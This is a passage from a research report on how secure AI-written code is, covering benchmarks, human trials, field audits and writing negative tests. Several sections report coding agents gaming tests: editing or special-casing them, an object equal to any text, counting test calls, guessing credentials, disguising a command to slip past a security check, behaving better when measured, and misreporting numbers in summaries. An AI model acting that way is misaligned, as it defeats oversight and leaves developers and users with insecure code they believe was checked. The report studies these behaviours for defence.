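although $P_1$ gives Bob Alice's invoice. The reward is blind to the difference because Bob's request is not in $T$.

Training on this reward can still increase the number of leaking programs. Suppose that, before training, half of a model's attempts fail a test, 30% pass without comparing accounts, and 20% pass with the comparison. If training eliminates the failures and leaves the proportions among the passing programs alone, the share that leaks becomes

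$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.20}=0.60$$

The model now passes every time instead of half the time, and the share of its programs that leak invoices has doubled from 30% to 60%. The share of safe programs has also doubled, from 20% to 40%. The reward neither favoured nor penalised the leak.

Without the negative test, training can also slowly push the model away from the comparison, because every extra condition is another chance to make a mistake. If one in ten attempts at the comparison uses the wrong field and locks Alice out of her own invoice, attempts that include the comparison average a reward of 0.9, while otherwise correct attempts that omit it average 1. Adding the negative test reverses this, because $R(P_1)$ becomes 0 and $R(P_2)$ stays at 1.

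This is a simplified picture. Companies combine test scores with other kinds of training, and a model may also leave out the comparison because much of the human code it learned from leaves it out. The calculation shows that a test-based reward doesn't protect against the flaw, but only an experiment could show how much of the insecure code that models write results from that reward. Whatever the cause, a model can write working code far more often than secure code. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reports that this model scored 59.8% for working solutions and 19.0% for secure ones on 200 vulnerability-fixing tasks.

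### Passing the tests without doing the task

The leaking invoice function earns its reward without any trickery. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes such ordinary false positives, which come from incomplete tests, from reward hacking, in which a model gets its score by a route that defeats the purpose of the score. Suppose the developer has added the negative test, and the agent makes it pass with this line:

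```ts
  if (invoice === null || (id === 1041 && res.locals.accountId === "bob")) {
```

This change, known as special-casing, makes the function refuse Bob when he requests invoice 1041, which is what the test checks, but the function still gives him the other 9,989 invoices that are not his. An agent with permission to edit the test file could also delete the test or reverse what it expects. Both tricks leave something odd in the pull request for a reviewer to notice, whereas the original flaw was a missing condition, which is harder to spot.

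On ordinary tasks it is hard to count such tricks automatically, because a pass obtained by cheating looks like any other pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by building tasks that no honest program can pass. They started from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source projects. In the "one-off" version of each task, they changed the expected result of one test to contradict the written description. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added another that required a different result for the same input. Each version had 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 puzzles. The instructions told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

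GPT-5, the most capable model tested, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. The 54% is more worrying than the 76% because a model might take a single odd expected value for a detail the user wants, but no reading of a task makes two contradictory results correct.

Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. In one case, GPT-5 wrapped an error code in a new kind of object that was equal to any text, so two tests expecting different codes both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted how often a test called it and returned a different answer the second time.

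Zhong and colleagues also varied the conditions, and some of the effects were very large:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Conflicting puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| An option to hand the task to a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
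| An option to hand the task to a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The last row concerns the loop. Letting models try again after a failed test raised their honest pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also gave them more chances to cheat. The strict instructions had already told the models to stop if a test was wrong, but the option to hand over gave them a definite way to end the loop without passing. This option worked much less well for Claude Opus 4.1.

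Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but worsened results on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop and stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code that special-cased them. Detecting the cheating afterwards was harder. Two Claude models that read the transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case they missed, an agent justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility".

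### What 2026 models do

Newer models seem to cheat less, but still too often for a reviewer to ignore. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on testing a model), Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. ImpossibleBench uses different problems, so these percentages do not show how much models have improved since GPT-5.

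Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model from September, reports that the model's rate of successful cheating during training was at or near the lowest of any recent model. The model was also less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But some training tasks in which it operated a computer had accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and the behaviour spread to tasks outside that training. This is direct evidence that a badly designed reward can teach a model a habit that it carries into other tasks. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training.

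The same document describes another incident, during internal use at Anthropic, that is closer to a reviewer's concerns. A malfunctioning security check was blocking all of Fable 5.1's version-control commands, so the model rewrote a routine command to keep the check from recognising it. A separate safeguard blocked the attempt, and Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The fault makes the model's response more understandable, but an agent that treats a security check as one more error to get past could also try to evade a check that works.

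The best available figures for the current generation of models come from a quick independent test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a benchmark of tasks that tempt a model to take shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and nearly all of the cheating occurred in two of the environments. Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated in about 30% of runs. In some of its cheating runs, Fable 5.2 also gave numbers in its summary that differed from the ones in its code.

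The 10% may be too favourable. In one of the tempting tasks, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If a model behaves better when it has reason to think it is being measured, benchmarks will understate how often it cheats in a company's own code. peralice calls the work very tentative. The line was chosen because it had looked the most telling in earlier tests, so the effect could well be smaller on other tasks.

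Gui studied a different shortcut, finding the answer instead of working it out. Gui chose 20 tasks from three large projects, including Linux, to be hard enough to provoke cheating. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. Gui had removed every later version of the code and blocked the network, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Agents looked for later commits (saved versions of the project), then for deleted ones in the raw storage of Git, the version-control system, and finally across the rest of the disk.

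Gui's count probably includes some innocent behaviour. Gui puts listing installed packages and header files in the most severe category, but some of the tasks involved a missing header or a package dependency, and an honest engineer would look in the same places. Searching Git's storage for deleted commits is harder to excuse. Gui, who had no access to the models' training, believes they learned this in training environments where someone had left the answer in the project's history. That fits what Anthropic saw with the guessed credentials.

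### A compiler with many bugs and no sign of cheating

A coding agent can develop software against a small set of tests without cheating on them. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) examined Axon, a compiler that Claude wrote under a developer's supervision. Axon's core has machine-checked proofs, but some other parts have none, including the parser, which reads programs, and the printer, which writes out processor instructions. A small set of benchmark programs had guided development, and an agent could have satisfied it with a compiler that handled little else. Rinard therefore tested Axon on millions of random programs that it had never processed.

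At first, 82% of 8,200 random sequences of processor instructions exposed a defect, and Axon's parser failed on all 13.77 million random programs that another component had printed as text. An agent fixed the first problem with five repairs and the second with four, most of them only a few lines long. Afterwards, 4,600 new instruction sequences and 18 million new programs produced no failures.

A handful of small repairs made Axon work on everything outside its benchmarks, which could not have happened if it had been special-casing the benchmarks. Rinard also read the code around each defect and found no evidence of reward hacking in the compiler or the repairs. The parser failed completely, apparently because nobody had ever run it together with the printer. This was another ordinary false positive, in which the agent had worked honestly but the code its tests didn't cover was full of mistakes.

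The result has limits, most of which Rinard acknowledges. Axon is one compiler for a small language, and compilers are unusually well understood. The proofs also made cheating harder than it would be in most projects, and a supervising developer may have discouraged it. The result therefore does not contradict the findings on impossible tasks, which no agent could complete honestly. It suggests that a reviewer who finds a serious flaw in an agent's code should first suspect a missing test.

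### Repeated revision and security

A developer who is uneasy about an agent's code may ask it to improve the code again. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed code through ten rounds of revision under several kinds of prompt. Vulnerabilities accumulated, and later rounds introduced them at a higher rate than early ones. Some rounds improved security, but new and subtler flaws in later rounds often cancelled the gain. Even when the prompt explicitly asked for better security, the models fixed obvious flaws but added others. The code also became more complex, and more complex code tended to have more vulnerabilities. Each version generally looked more sophisticated than the last, so a reviewer could easily have thought the code was improving.

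*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 96 chains of revisions by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Security degraded at a rate of 28.6% even when the prompts asked the model to harden the code. The paper attributes this to the model having to balance security against speed, completeness and tidiness in every round, and gradually giving less weight to a security requirement stated only in the prompt. The model might, for example, delete a check on incoming data while simplifying a function. In the invoice function, a revision could remove the single condition that compares accounts, and every test of Alice's requests would still pass.

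Axon also went through many rounds of AI revision, and it got better. This may be partly because the Claude model that repaired it is far more capable than GPT-4o, but the new information in each round probably mattered more. Rinard's agent received new failures from random tests and had to show that each repair held on further tests. A prompt to "make this more secure" adds no facts about the code, so the model can only reread what it wrote and guess again. Repeated revision is therefore no substitute for a check that can fail. Revising until a scanner reports no problems, which a later section covers, is only as reliable as the scanner.

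### How far agents resemble developers

Coding agents, like the developers in the password experiments, tend to finish when the requested feature works, and neither group gets an error message when a protection is missing. Explicit instructions also make a large difference to both. A single sentence made freelancers far more likely to hash passwords, and stricter wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting puzzles. The parallel is loose, because the freelancers' instruction concerned security and GPT-5's concerned faulty tests. The revision experiments also suggest that asking a model for security in general terms helps much less.

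The causes are different, though. Most of the freelancers who stored passwords in plaintext were following a task description that didn't mention security. A model's stopping rule, by contrast, comes partly from repeated rewards for working code during training, so its developer can change it for every user at once, for better or worse. Freelancers also misunderstood Base64 and cut corners, but they had no tests to rewrite, so the password experiments have no counterpart to reward hacking.

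An agent can also do extra checking faster than a person, which helps the reviewer. It can write a negative test for every address in an application in minutes and run them all after each edit. It may not do this unless asked, and a reviewer should read the tests as carefully as the code, since the same agent may have written both. But once someone has stated that an invoice belongs to one account, enforcing that rule in every later round of the loop takes very little work.

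## How often working AI-written code is insecure

If a working pull request from a coding agent touches a security-sensitive feature, such as a login page or the invoice function, a reasonable starting estimate for current models is about a 50% chance that it contains a vulnerability. In the most recent benchmark results, between a quarter and three fifths of working solutions were insecure. The chance is probably much lower for an ordinary change, but nobody seems to have measured it well. For a whole application that nobody has reviewed, it is safest to assume at least one vulnerability.

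Many published figures that appear to measure how often working AI-written code is insecure count something else, such as scanner warnings or whole applications. A reviewer has to know how a figure was produced before using it.

### Two pass rates

A benchmark that measures both function and security runs two sets of tests on each solution. The functional tests use the new feature as intended, and the security tests try to misuse it. Suppose a model attempts $n$ tasks, $W$ of its solutions pass the functional tests, and $B$ pass both sets. Then

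$$\text{working}=\frac{W}{n},\qquad \text{working and secure}=\frac{B}{n},\qquad \text{insecure share of working code}=1-\frac{B}{W}$$

*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) calls the share of code that works pass@1 and the share that both works and is secure sec_pass@1. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) call them FuncPass and SecPass in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* Leaderboards usually show only these two rates, but a reviewer needs the share of working code that is insecure, because code that fails its functional tests seldom reaches review.

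Haynes (2026) reports in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that 57% of Claude Fable 5.1's working solutions were insecure. In a test with 179 scored tasks, the model produced 156 working solutions, and 67 of those were also secure. This gave it a secure score of 37% across all the tasks. The other 63% includes the 13% of solutions that didn't work, so it isn't the rate of insecure code.

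### Three benchmarks that score both

In BaxBench, a model writes the complete server side of a small web application from a formal description of its addresses. The benchmark combines 28 applications with 14 web frameworks (libraries that handle the routine parts of a web application), for a total of 392 tasks. A test program then attacks each application while it runs. In the first results, from 2025, the best model wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

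*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites a published score for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which 56% of programs both worked and withstood the attacks. When Farinha reran the 28 applications in a single framework, Opus 4.5 produced 26 working programs, and attacks broke 9 of them. With Claude Opus 4.7 working as an agent, attacks broke 7 of 23 working programs in one framework and 6 of 24 in another. These runs are so small that the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

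BaxBench may understate what models can do. *SecPI* (2026) suggests that BaxBench's unusual format, which requires the whole program in one reply, lowers scores. The format probably affects how many programs work more than how many of the working ones are secure. Farinha raises the more important objection that the standard prompt states no security requirements, so a model can fail because it couldn't write a protection or because it didn't guess that the protection was required. Both kinds of failure seem to occur, since a prompt that named the tested weaknesses raised the published score of Opus 4.5 from 56% to only 69%.

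Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from large open-source Python projects. To make each task, they found a vulnerability that a project had fixed, went back to the version before the fix, and removed the whole flawed feature. The agent rewrites the feature from a description. The project's own tests check whether the feature works, and the tests that came with the historical fix check whether the flaw has returned.

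One task involves the compiler for Vyper, a programming language for blockchain contracts. In the secure version, the compiled program copies the contents of an array before it records the array's new length. Haynes points out that swapping those two steps would still let every functional test pass, but the program could write outside the array.

Zhao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of agent and model, and on average only about 10% of solutions both worked and were secure. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, has since tested newer models on an extended version of the benchmark with 200 tasks. Compagna (2026) explains in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that the scores leave out a few of these tasks because their security tests demand details an agent would be very unlikely to guess. Agents received a general reminder about security in both versions, so the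 results don't show how they perform when the prompt doesn't mention security.

The historical fixes are public, so a model may also have memorized them in training. Endor Labs looks for memorized fixes and removes them from the scores. This lowers the secure score of Claude Opus 5 from 46% to 32% and that of Fable 5.1 from 41% to 37%, which puts Fable 5.1 ahead. A language model makes the final decision on each suspicious case, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference.

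CodeSecEval consists of 255 short Python tasks, each with about four functional tests and five security tests. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure Code Generation*, give results for five models, of which GPT-5 did best. The last column of this table is the one to use as a starting estimate:

| Benchmark and run | Tasks | Model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
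|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, Farinha | 28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 61% | 35% |
| BaxBench, Farinha | 28 | Claude Opus 4.7, first framework | 82% | 57% | 30% |
| BaxBench, Farinha | 28 | Claude Opus 4.7, second framework | 86% | 64% | 25% |
| SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues | 186 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 12% | 79% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs | 179 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87% | 37% | 57% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs | 179 | GPT-6 Astra | 82% | 34% | 59% |
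| CodeSecEval, Wang and colleagues | 255 | GPT-5 | 46% | 22% | 52% |

The CodeSecEval figure is the least reliable of these because some of the tests are extremely strict. In one task, the model has to complete a function named `getPickleData`, described only as "Return deserialized data". Pickle is a Python format for saving data, and loading a pickle from a stranger can run the stranger's code. The obvious solution loads the pickle, which is unsafe, but to pass, the function has to reject every pickle and read data in the JSON format instead.

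Another task is to list the files in a directory. A solution that uses Python's `os.listdir` runs no system command, so it avoids the command injection that the task is meant to detect. It would still fail the tests, because it raises the wrong kind of error for an empty directory name. GPT-5 passed all the tests on only 3.5% of the tasks in the part of the benchmark that contains the pickle example, compared with 37.9% in the other part. Some of these failures must be due more to the tests than to the model.

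### Veracode's 56%

Veracode, which sells code scanning, has tested more than 100 models on the same kind of task. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56%. The rate was 55% when the series began, according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026).

Each of the 80 tasks is an unfinished piece of code that a model can complete in a secure or an insecure way. The prompts contain no security instructions, and Veracode checks the result with its own scanner. Models now write syntactically correct code nearly 100% of the time. That is a much lower bar than passing the functional tests in BaxBench or SusVibes, so Veracode's figure describes code that compiles but may not work.

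The average also hides enormous differences, which Underhill (2026), in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, sets out:

| Group | Security pass rate |
|---|---|
| Python | 63% |
| Java | about 30% |
| Choice of cryptographic algorithm | about 87% |
| SQL injection | about 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (a visitor's text runs as code in another visitor's browser) | about 15% |
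| Log injection (a visitor's text forges entries in the application's log) | about 12% |
| GPT-5.5, the best of the 11 newest models | 68% |
| Six of the 11 newest models | 50–53% |

The unweighted average rate of secure code across the four flaw types is 49%. It would have been 85% if Veracode had tested only cryptography and SQL injection, and about 14% if it had tested only cross-site scripting and log injection. Because the headline number depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the models, a reviewer would do better to use the separate rates. Pages that display text from users need a closer look than database queries, which are usually secure.

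Differences like these may also come partly from the libraries the code uses. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had two agents build the same web application in 12 sessions and ran 33 attacks against the results. They concluded that the scores mostly reflected the framework. A framework that makes displayed text harmless by default protects the application whether or not the model writes code to do so.

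### Trials with people

Benchmarks leave out the developer, who may correct a model's mistakes or add new ones. In an influential trial published in 2023, Perry and colleagues gave security-related tasks to 47 students and professionals. Those with access to an assistant built on an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code than those without it.

Two other early trials had different results. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, and those with an AI assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. In a trial with 25 participants, Asare and colleagues found that those using GitHub Copilot wrote more secure solutions to the harder of two problems, but found no difference on the easier one. All three trials used models that are now long out of date.

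*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial. The researchers hired freelancers to write the registration, login and link-editing functions of a small website in Python, and told them all to pay attention to security. One group could not use AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. Each group had 53 members after the researchers excluded people who had used the wrong tools.

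Of the 159 submissions, 138 worked. Two researchers checked each of these for five flaws, and a submission earned one point for each flaw it avoided:

| Share of working submissions with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
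| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| **Mean score out of 5** | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |

The mean scores did not differ significantly in the statistical sense. However, the comparison between paid Gemini and no AI came fairly close ($p = 0.065$), and a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. The gain in password storage is consistent with the password experiments, in which AI assistants seemed to help people who were already trying to protect the password.

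Programming experience did have a significant effect. An extra standard deviation of experience, roughly five years, multiplied the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.23 according to the paper's table and 1.43 according to its text. Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace experience. This seems too strong, because paid Gemini multiplied the odds by 1.54 in the same analysis. That estimate is less certain, but it gives no reason to think five years of experience protects code better than the assistant does.

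Security experience, by contrast, did not significantly affect the score. Among people who worked without AI, those with security experience averaged 1.81 and those with none averaged 1.80. Among people who used paid Gemini, the averages were 2.00 and 2.68. Jost and colleagues suggest that people who felt confident about security may have paid less attention to it. The subgroups had only 19 to 31 members, so the difference may not replicate.

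The first column may be the most useful result for a reviewer. Freelancers who used no AI and knew that security counted still submitted working code with an average of 3.2 of the five flaws.

### AI-written code in public projects

Field studies examine code that people have published, but they first have to establish that an AI model wrote it. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, for configuration files and page labels left by two tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and found 74,800 projects. They kept those whose first commit carried an AI marker, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, and in which marked commits made up at least 90% of all commits and 90% of the lines. These and some quality filters left 9,041 applications.

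Deng and colleagues randomly sampled 200 live web applications. Four AI auditors examined each one, an agent tested whether an attacker could exploit the reported flaws, and two of the researchers confirmed the remaining flaws by hand. They found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the applications (91%). They found 1,186 vulnerabilities in total and rated about two thirds of them as high or critical. Broken access control, the category that includes the invoice flaw, was the most common and affected 64% of the applications.

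Deng and colleagues used the code and its history to work out why the vulnerabilities arose. They attribute 63% to gaps in the agent's or user's security knowledge and 23% to putting visible function ahead of security. The second group includes 100 cases, or 8% of the total, in which someone weakened a protection to clear a visible error. This is the habit closest to "writing code until it compiles", and it appears to cause a fairly small share of the flaws.

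The 91% figure is reliable for these applications. Two outside researchers reviewed 20 of them without seeing the audit's results and found nothing it had missed. But the 90% threshold selects projects in which people did very little, and half of the projects in the full collection went from first to last commit in about eight days or less. A company that reviews its agents' work should expect a lower rate.

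Schreiber and Tippe studied 7,703 files attributed to AI tools in public GitHub projects. Surikov (2026) reports in *Securing AI-Generated Code* that they found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python. The sample includes only files that someone had labelled as AI-written, and people who do that may not be typical.

Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar had traced 74 vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026, according to *VibeGuard* (2026). Some flaws in AI-written code therefore reach software that people use. The count is almost certainly too low, since nobody can trace a flaw to a tool that left no mark in the project's history. It also can't be converted to a rate, because nobody knows how much AI-written code the 74 came from.

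### From a chosen task to all code

In 2025 Veracode reported that models had introduced a vulnerability in 45% of its test cases. It had chosen the 80 tasks for their known potential for vulnerabilities, so the result does not support the claim about "nearly half of all development tasks" in the headline of Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). In an older study, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, also using tasks built around dangerous weaknesses.

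Let $q$ be the share of everyday coding tasks that resemble the chosen ones, $a$ the failure rate on those tasks, and $b$ the failure rate on everything else. The failure rate for all code is then

$$q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

Suppose AI-written code is insecure 45% of the time on tasks like Veracode's and 1% of the time on other tasks. If a tenth of everyday tasks resemble Veracode's, the overall rate is 5.4%. If half of them do, it is 23%. Veracode measured the rate on its own tasks, but there seems to be no good estimate of how many everyday tasks resemble them. That share must vary a great deal between, say, a payment system and a program that draws charts.

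The unit of counting matters just as much. Imagine an application with 60 functions that handle requests, each with an independent 4% chance of a vulnerability. The chance that the application has at least one is

$$1-(1-0.04)^{60}\approx 0.91$$

The same code would be 4% insecure if a study counted functions and 91% insecure if it counted applications. This is one reason Schreiber and Tippe's figure of 12.1% does not contradict Deng and colleagues' figure of 91%. The audits also differed, since Deng and colleagues looked for flaws in the whole running application.

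Scanners both raise false alarms and miss real flaws. As described earlier, Semgrep flagged repaired functions about as often as vulnerable ones. Even with AI auditors, Deng and colleagues confirmed only 56% of the 2,125 distinct flaws reported, and the rest were wrong or unproven. Scanners also miss most access-control flaws, which were the most common kind in that audit. Veracode's 44% failure rate could therefore be too high for the flaws it covers and still leave out the kind that a reviewer is most likely to encounter.

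None of the benchmark figures shows that models write less secure code than people do. Human programmers originally wrote every feature in SusVibes, but Zhao and colleagues selected only features whose original code was insecure, so the human score is zero by design. An agent whose working solutions are secure 43% of the time did better than those original attempts, but that is little evidence of how it compares with programmers in general. A fair comparison would give the same tasks to new programmers.

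Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of their sample, while OWASP statistics put it in only 3.7% of applications. They rightly warn against comparing the two figures, because the software and methods were so different. *VibeGuard* cites a finding by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, that AI-generated code had 1.7 times as many issues of all kinds, not just security issues, as human-written code. The Gemini trial is still the best direct comparison here, and it found no disadvantage from using AI.

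### Security and capability

Veracode's series is the main evidence that security has barely improved as models have become more capable. The average security score rose by one percentage point in a year when models improved greatly at most other tasks. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) averaged 53%, and smaller ones 51%. Models that reason before answering did somewhat better, averaging 56%, compared with 51% for those that don't.

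In some comparisons, a newer model did worse on security than its predecessor. Surikov had four Claude models write Python code for 26 security-sensitive prompts and ran two scanners on the results. The scanners raised no warning on 47% of the programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35% of those by its successor, Sonnet 5. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro solved far more SusVibes tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on the tasks that all their models could solve, its solutions were secure less often (21% against 30%).

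The strongest evidence of improvement comes from the same benchmark. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) and the later results from Haynes allow a comparison of eight models that all ran in the same harness, Claude Code:

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code | Working but insecure, per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% | 39 |
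| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% | 50 |

From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the models got much better at writing working code, but the secure share barely changed. At about that time, Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* (2026) concluded that agents were not getting better at writing safe code. That conclusion was reasonable given the data then, but it is now out of date because the secure share has since roughly tripled. GPT-6 Astra, from a different company, reached almost the same level as Fable 5.1.

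The individual scores are approximate. In April, *Claude Opus 4.7 sets new records* (Haynes, 2026) reported a secure score of 22.9% for Opus 4.7 with the Cursor harness, while the June leaderboard lists the same combination at 18.4%. Scores also vary with the harness. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports 29% for Fable 5.0 with Cursor, about ten points more than with Claude Code. But neither effect is large enough to explain a rise from 6% to 37%.

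Both series can be accurate. The models Veracode tests complete a short piece of code without being told anything about security, while the agents Endor Labs tests can read a whole project and run its tests, and are told to follow good security practice. Newer models may have become much better at using that context and following that instruction, but write no safer code when they have neither. Veracode's average also includes many weaker models, and the best model scored 12 points above that average. A team that uses a leading model as an agent should probably give more weight to the rise in the Endor Labs results than to Veracode's flat average.

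Even so, the improvement has not reduced the number of insecure changes that reach a reviewer. For every 100 tasks, Sonnet 4 produced 39 solutions that worked but were insecure, and Fable 5.1 produced 50. Sonnet 4 failed on more than half of the tasks, and the functional tests would have stopped those attempts. Nearly nine in ten of Fable 5.1's solutions pass the functional tests, so more of the remaining flaws are ones that only a security check can catch.

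## Stating security requirements and testing them

Before any code is written, a team can add security requirements to its definition of finished. For example, "the invoice page works" becomes "the invoice page works, and Bob cannot use it to read Alice's invoices." The added requirement helps only if someone writes it down and sets up a test that fails when the code violates it.

### From a requirement to a failing test

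1. Name what needs protection.
2. State who may do what with it.
3. State what the application must refuse, and what reply it gives.
4. Write a negative test for each refusal before asking for the code.
5. Choose the libraries and confirm that they install where the developer or agent will work.
6. Put all of this into the request, and run the tests automatically on every pull request.

For the invoice function, the first three steps produce a short text:

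```text
Protect: invoices, including names, addresses and amounts.
Allow:   a logged-in customer may read invoices that belong to
         their own account.
Refuse:  every other request. Another account's invoice gets the
         same reply as an invoice that does not exist.
```

The second line takes the most thought. Duarte and colleagues describe authorization as a relation, "who may act on what", and the code often doesn't show what that relation should be. Someone who knows the business has to decide whether support staff may read any invoice, or whether an accountant may read a client's.

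A model can draft these rules, but a person should check them for missing conditions. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) had a model translate written rules into a policy language in a single attempt. The translation left out the ownership condition in 60% of the rules that depended on ownership. For example, a rule about "the assigned nurse" can become a rule about any nurse. The result is still valid code, so compiling it does not reveal the mistake.

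The fourth step turns the refusal into a test:

```ts
test("customers can read only their own invoices", async () => {
  const alice = await loginAs("alice");   // owns invoice 1041
  const bob = await loginAs("bob");       // owns invoice 2087

  expect((await alice.get("/invoices/1041")).status).toBe(200);
  expect((await bob.get("/invoices/2087")).status).toBe(200);

  const reply = await bob.get("/invoices/1041");
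  expect(reply.status).toBe(404);
  expect(reply.text).toBe("No such invoice");
});
```

The two permitted requests matter as much as the forbidden one. Without them, the test would also pass on an empty database, or on a function that refuses everyone. The original invoice function now fails:

```text
✕ customers can read only their own invoices
    Expected: 404
    Received: 200
```

The repaired version, which compares the accounts, passes. The request to the developer or agent can then be quite short:

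```text
Add GET /invoices/:id, which returns an invoice by its number.

A logged-in customer may read only invoices that belong to their own account. For any other invoice, the server must reply 404 "No such invoice". It must take the account from the login (res.locals.accountId), never from the request.

Use the libraries already in package.json and add no others.
The tests in invoices.access.test.ts must pass. Do not edit them.
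If a test contradicts this request, stop and explain.
```

The last line gives an agent a way to finish without cheating, which made a large difference to GPT-5 on the impossible tasks.

### Choosing the libraries in advance

The line about libraries would have helped the students who gave up on bcrypt when it didn't import. Agents can have similar trouble. One of the programs in Farinha's tests failed because it used a hash library that wasn't installed.

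Leaving the choice to the agent has another drawback. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two coding agents build 100 small web applications, each with and without a fixed paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph raised the number of outside packages each application declared from about three to more than six. Some of these packages were unnecessary. Among pairs of JavaScript applications that had no user accounts, 95% of those built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 45% of those built without it. A requirement copied from a general list can evidently lead an agent to build a feature that nobody wanted.

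The extra packages also brought known flaws. Of the JavaScript applications built with the paragraph, 67 used at least one of three packages that compile extra code during installation, such as `bcrypt`. These applications averaged 5.1 serious security warnings about their dependencies. Another 12 used only substitutes such as `bcryptjs`, which do the same jobs without compiling extra code, and had no such warnings. Andročec noticed this pattern after the experiment, so it still needs a proper test. The warnings are mostly about installation tools, where flaws are probably less dangerous than in code that answers requests. But specifying which package to use takes only a few words, and a package that installs easily is less likely to produce the errors that tempt people to remove a protection.

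### Asking people for a specification

Asking developers to plan first, without mentioning security, made only a small difference in one study. Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, asked 138 developers to write code that stores a password. They told 61 of them to write a specification first, in any form. On the seven-point password score, these 61 averaged 1.03, and the other 77 averaged 0.47. The difference was statistically significant, but 34 of the 61 still scored 0. Only two developers scored 6, both in the group told to write a specification.

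The comparison is slightly less clear because 43 of the other 77 participants said they had written a specification anyway. Those 43 averaged only 0.53, perhaps because some wrote the specification afterwards, when the questionnaire asked about it. The participants came from a study-recruitment website, could answer in pseudocode, and mostly had little experience with cryptography. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about professional teams, but the prompt probably had a real effect, since the researchers assigned it at random.

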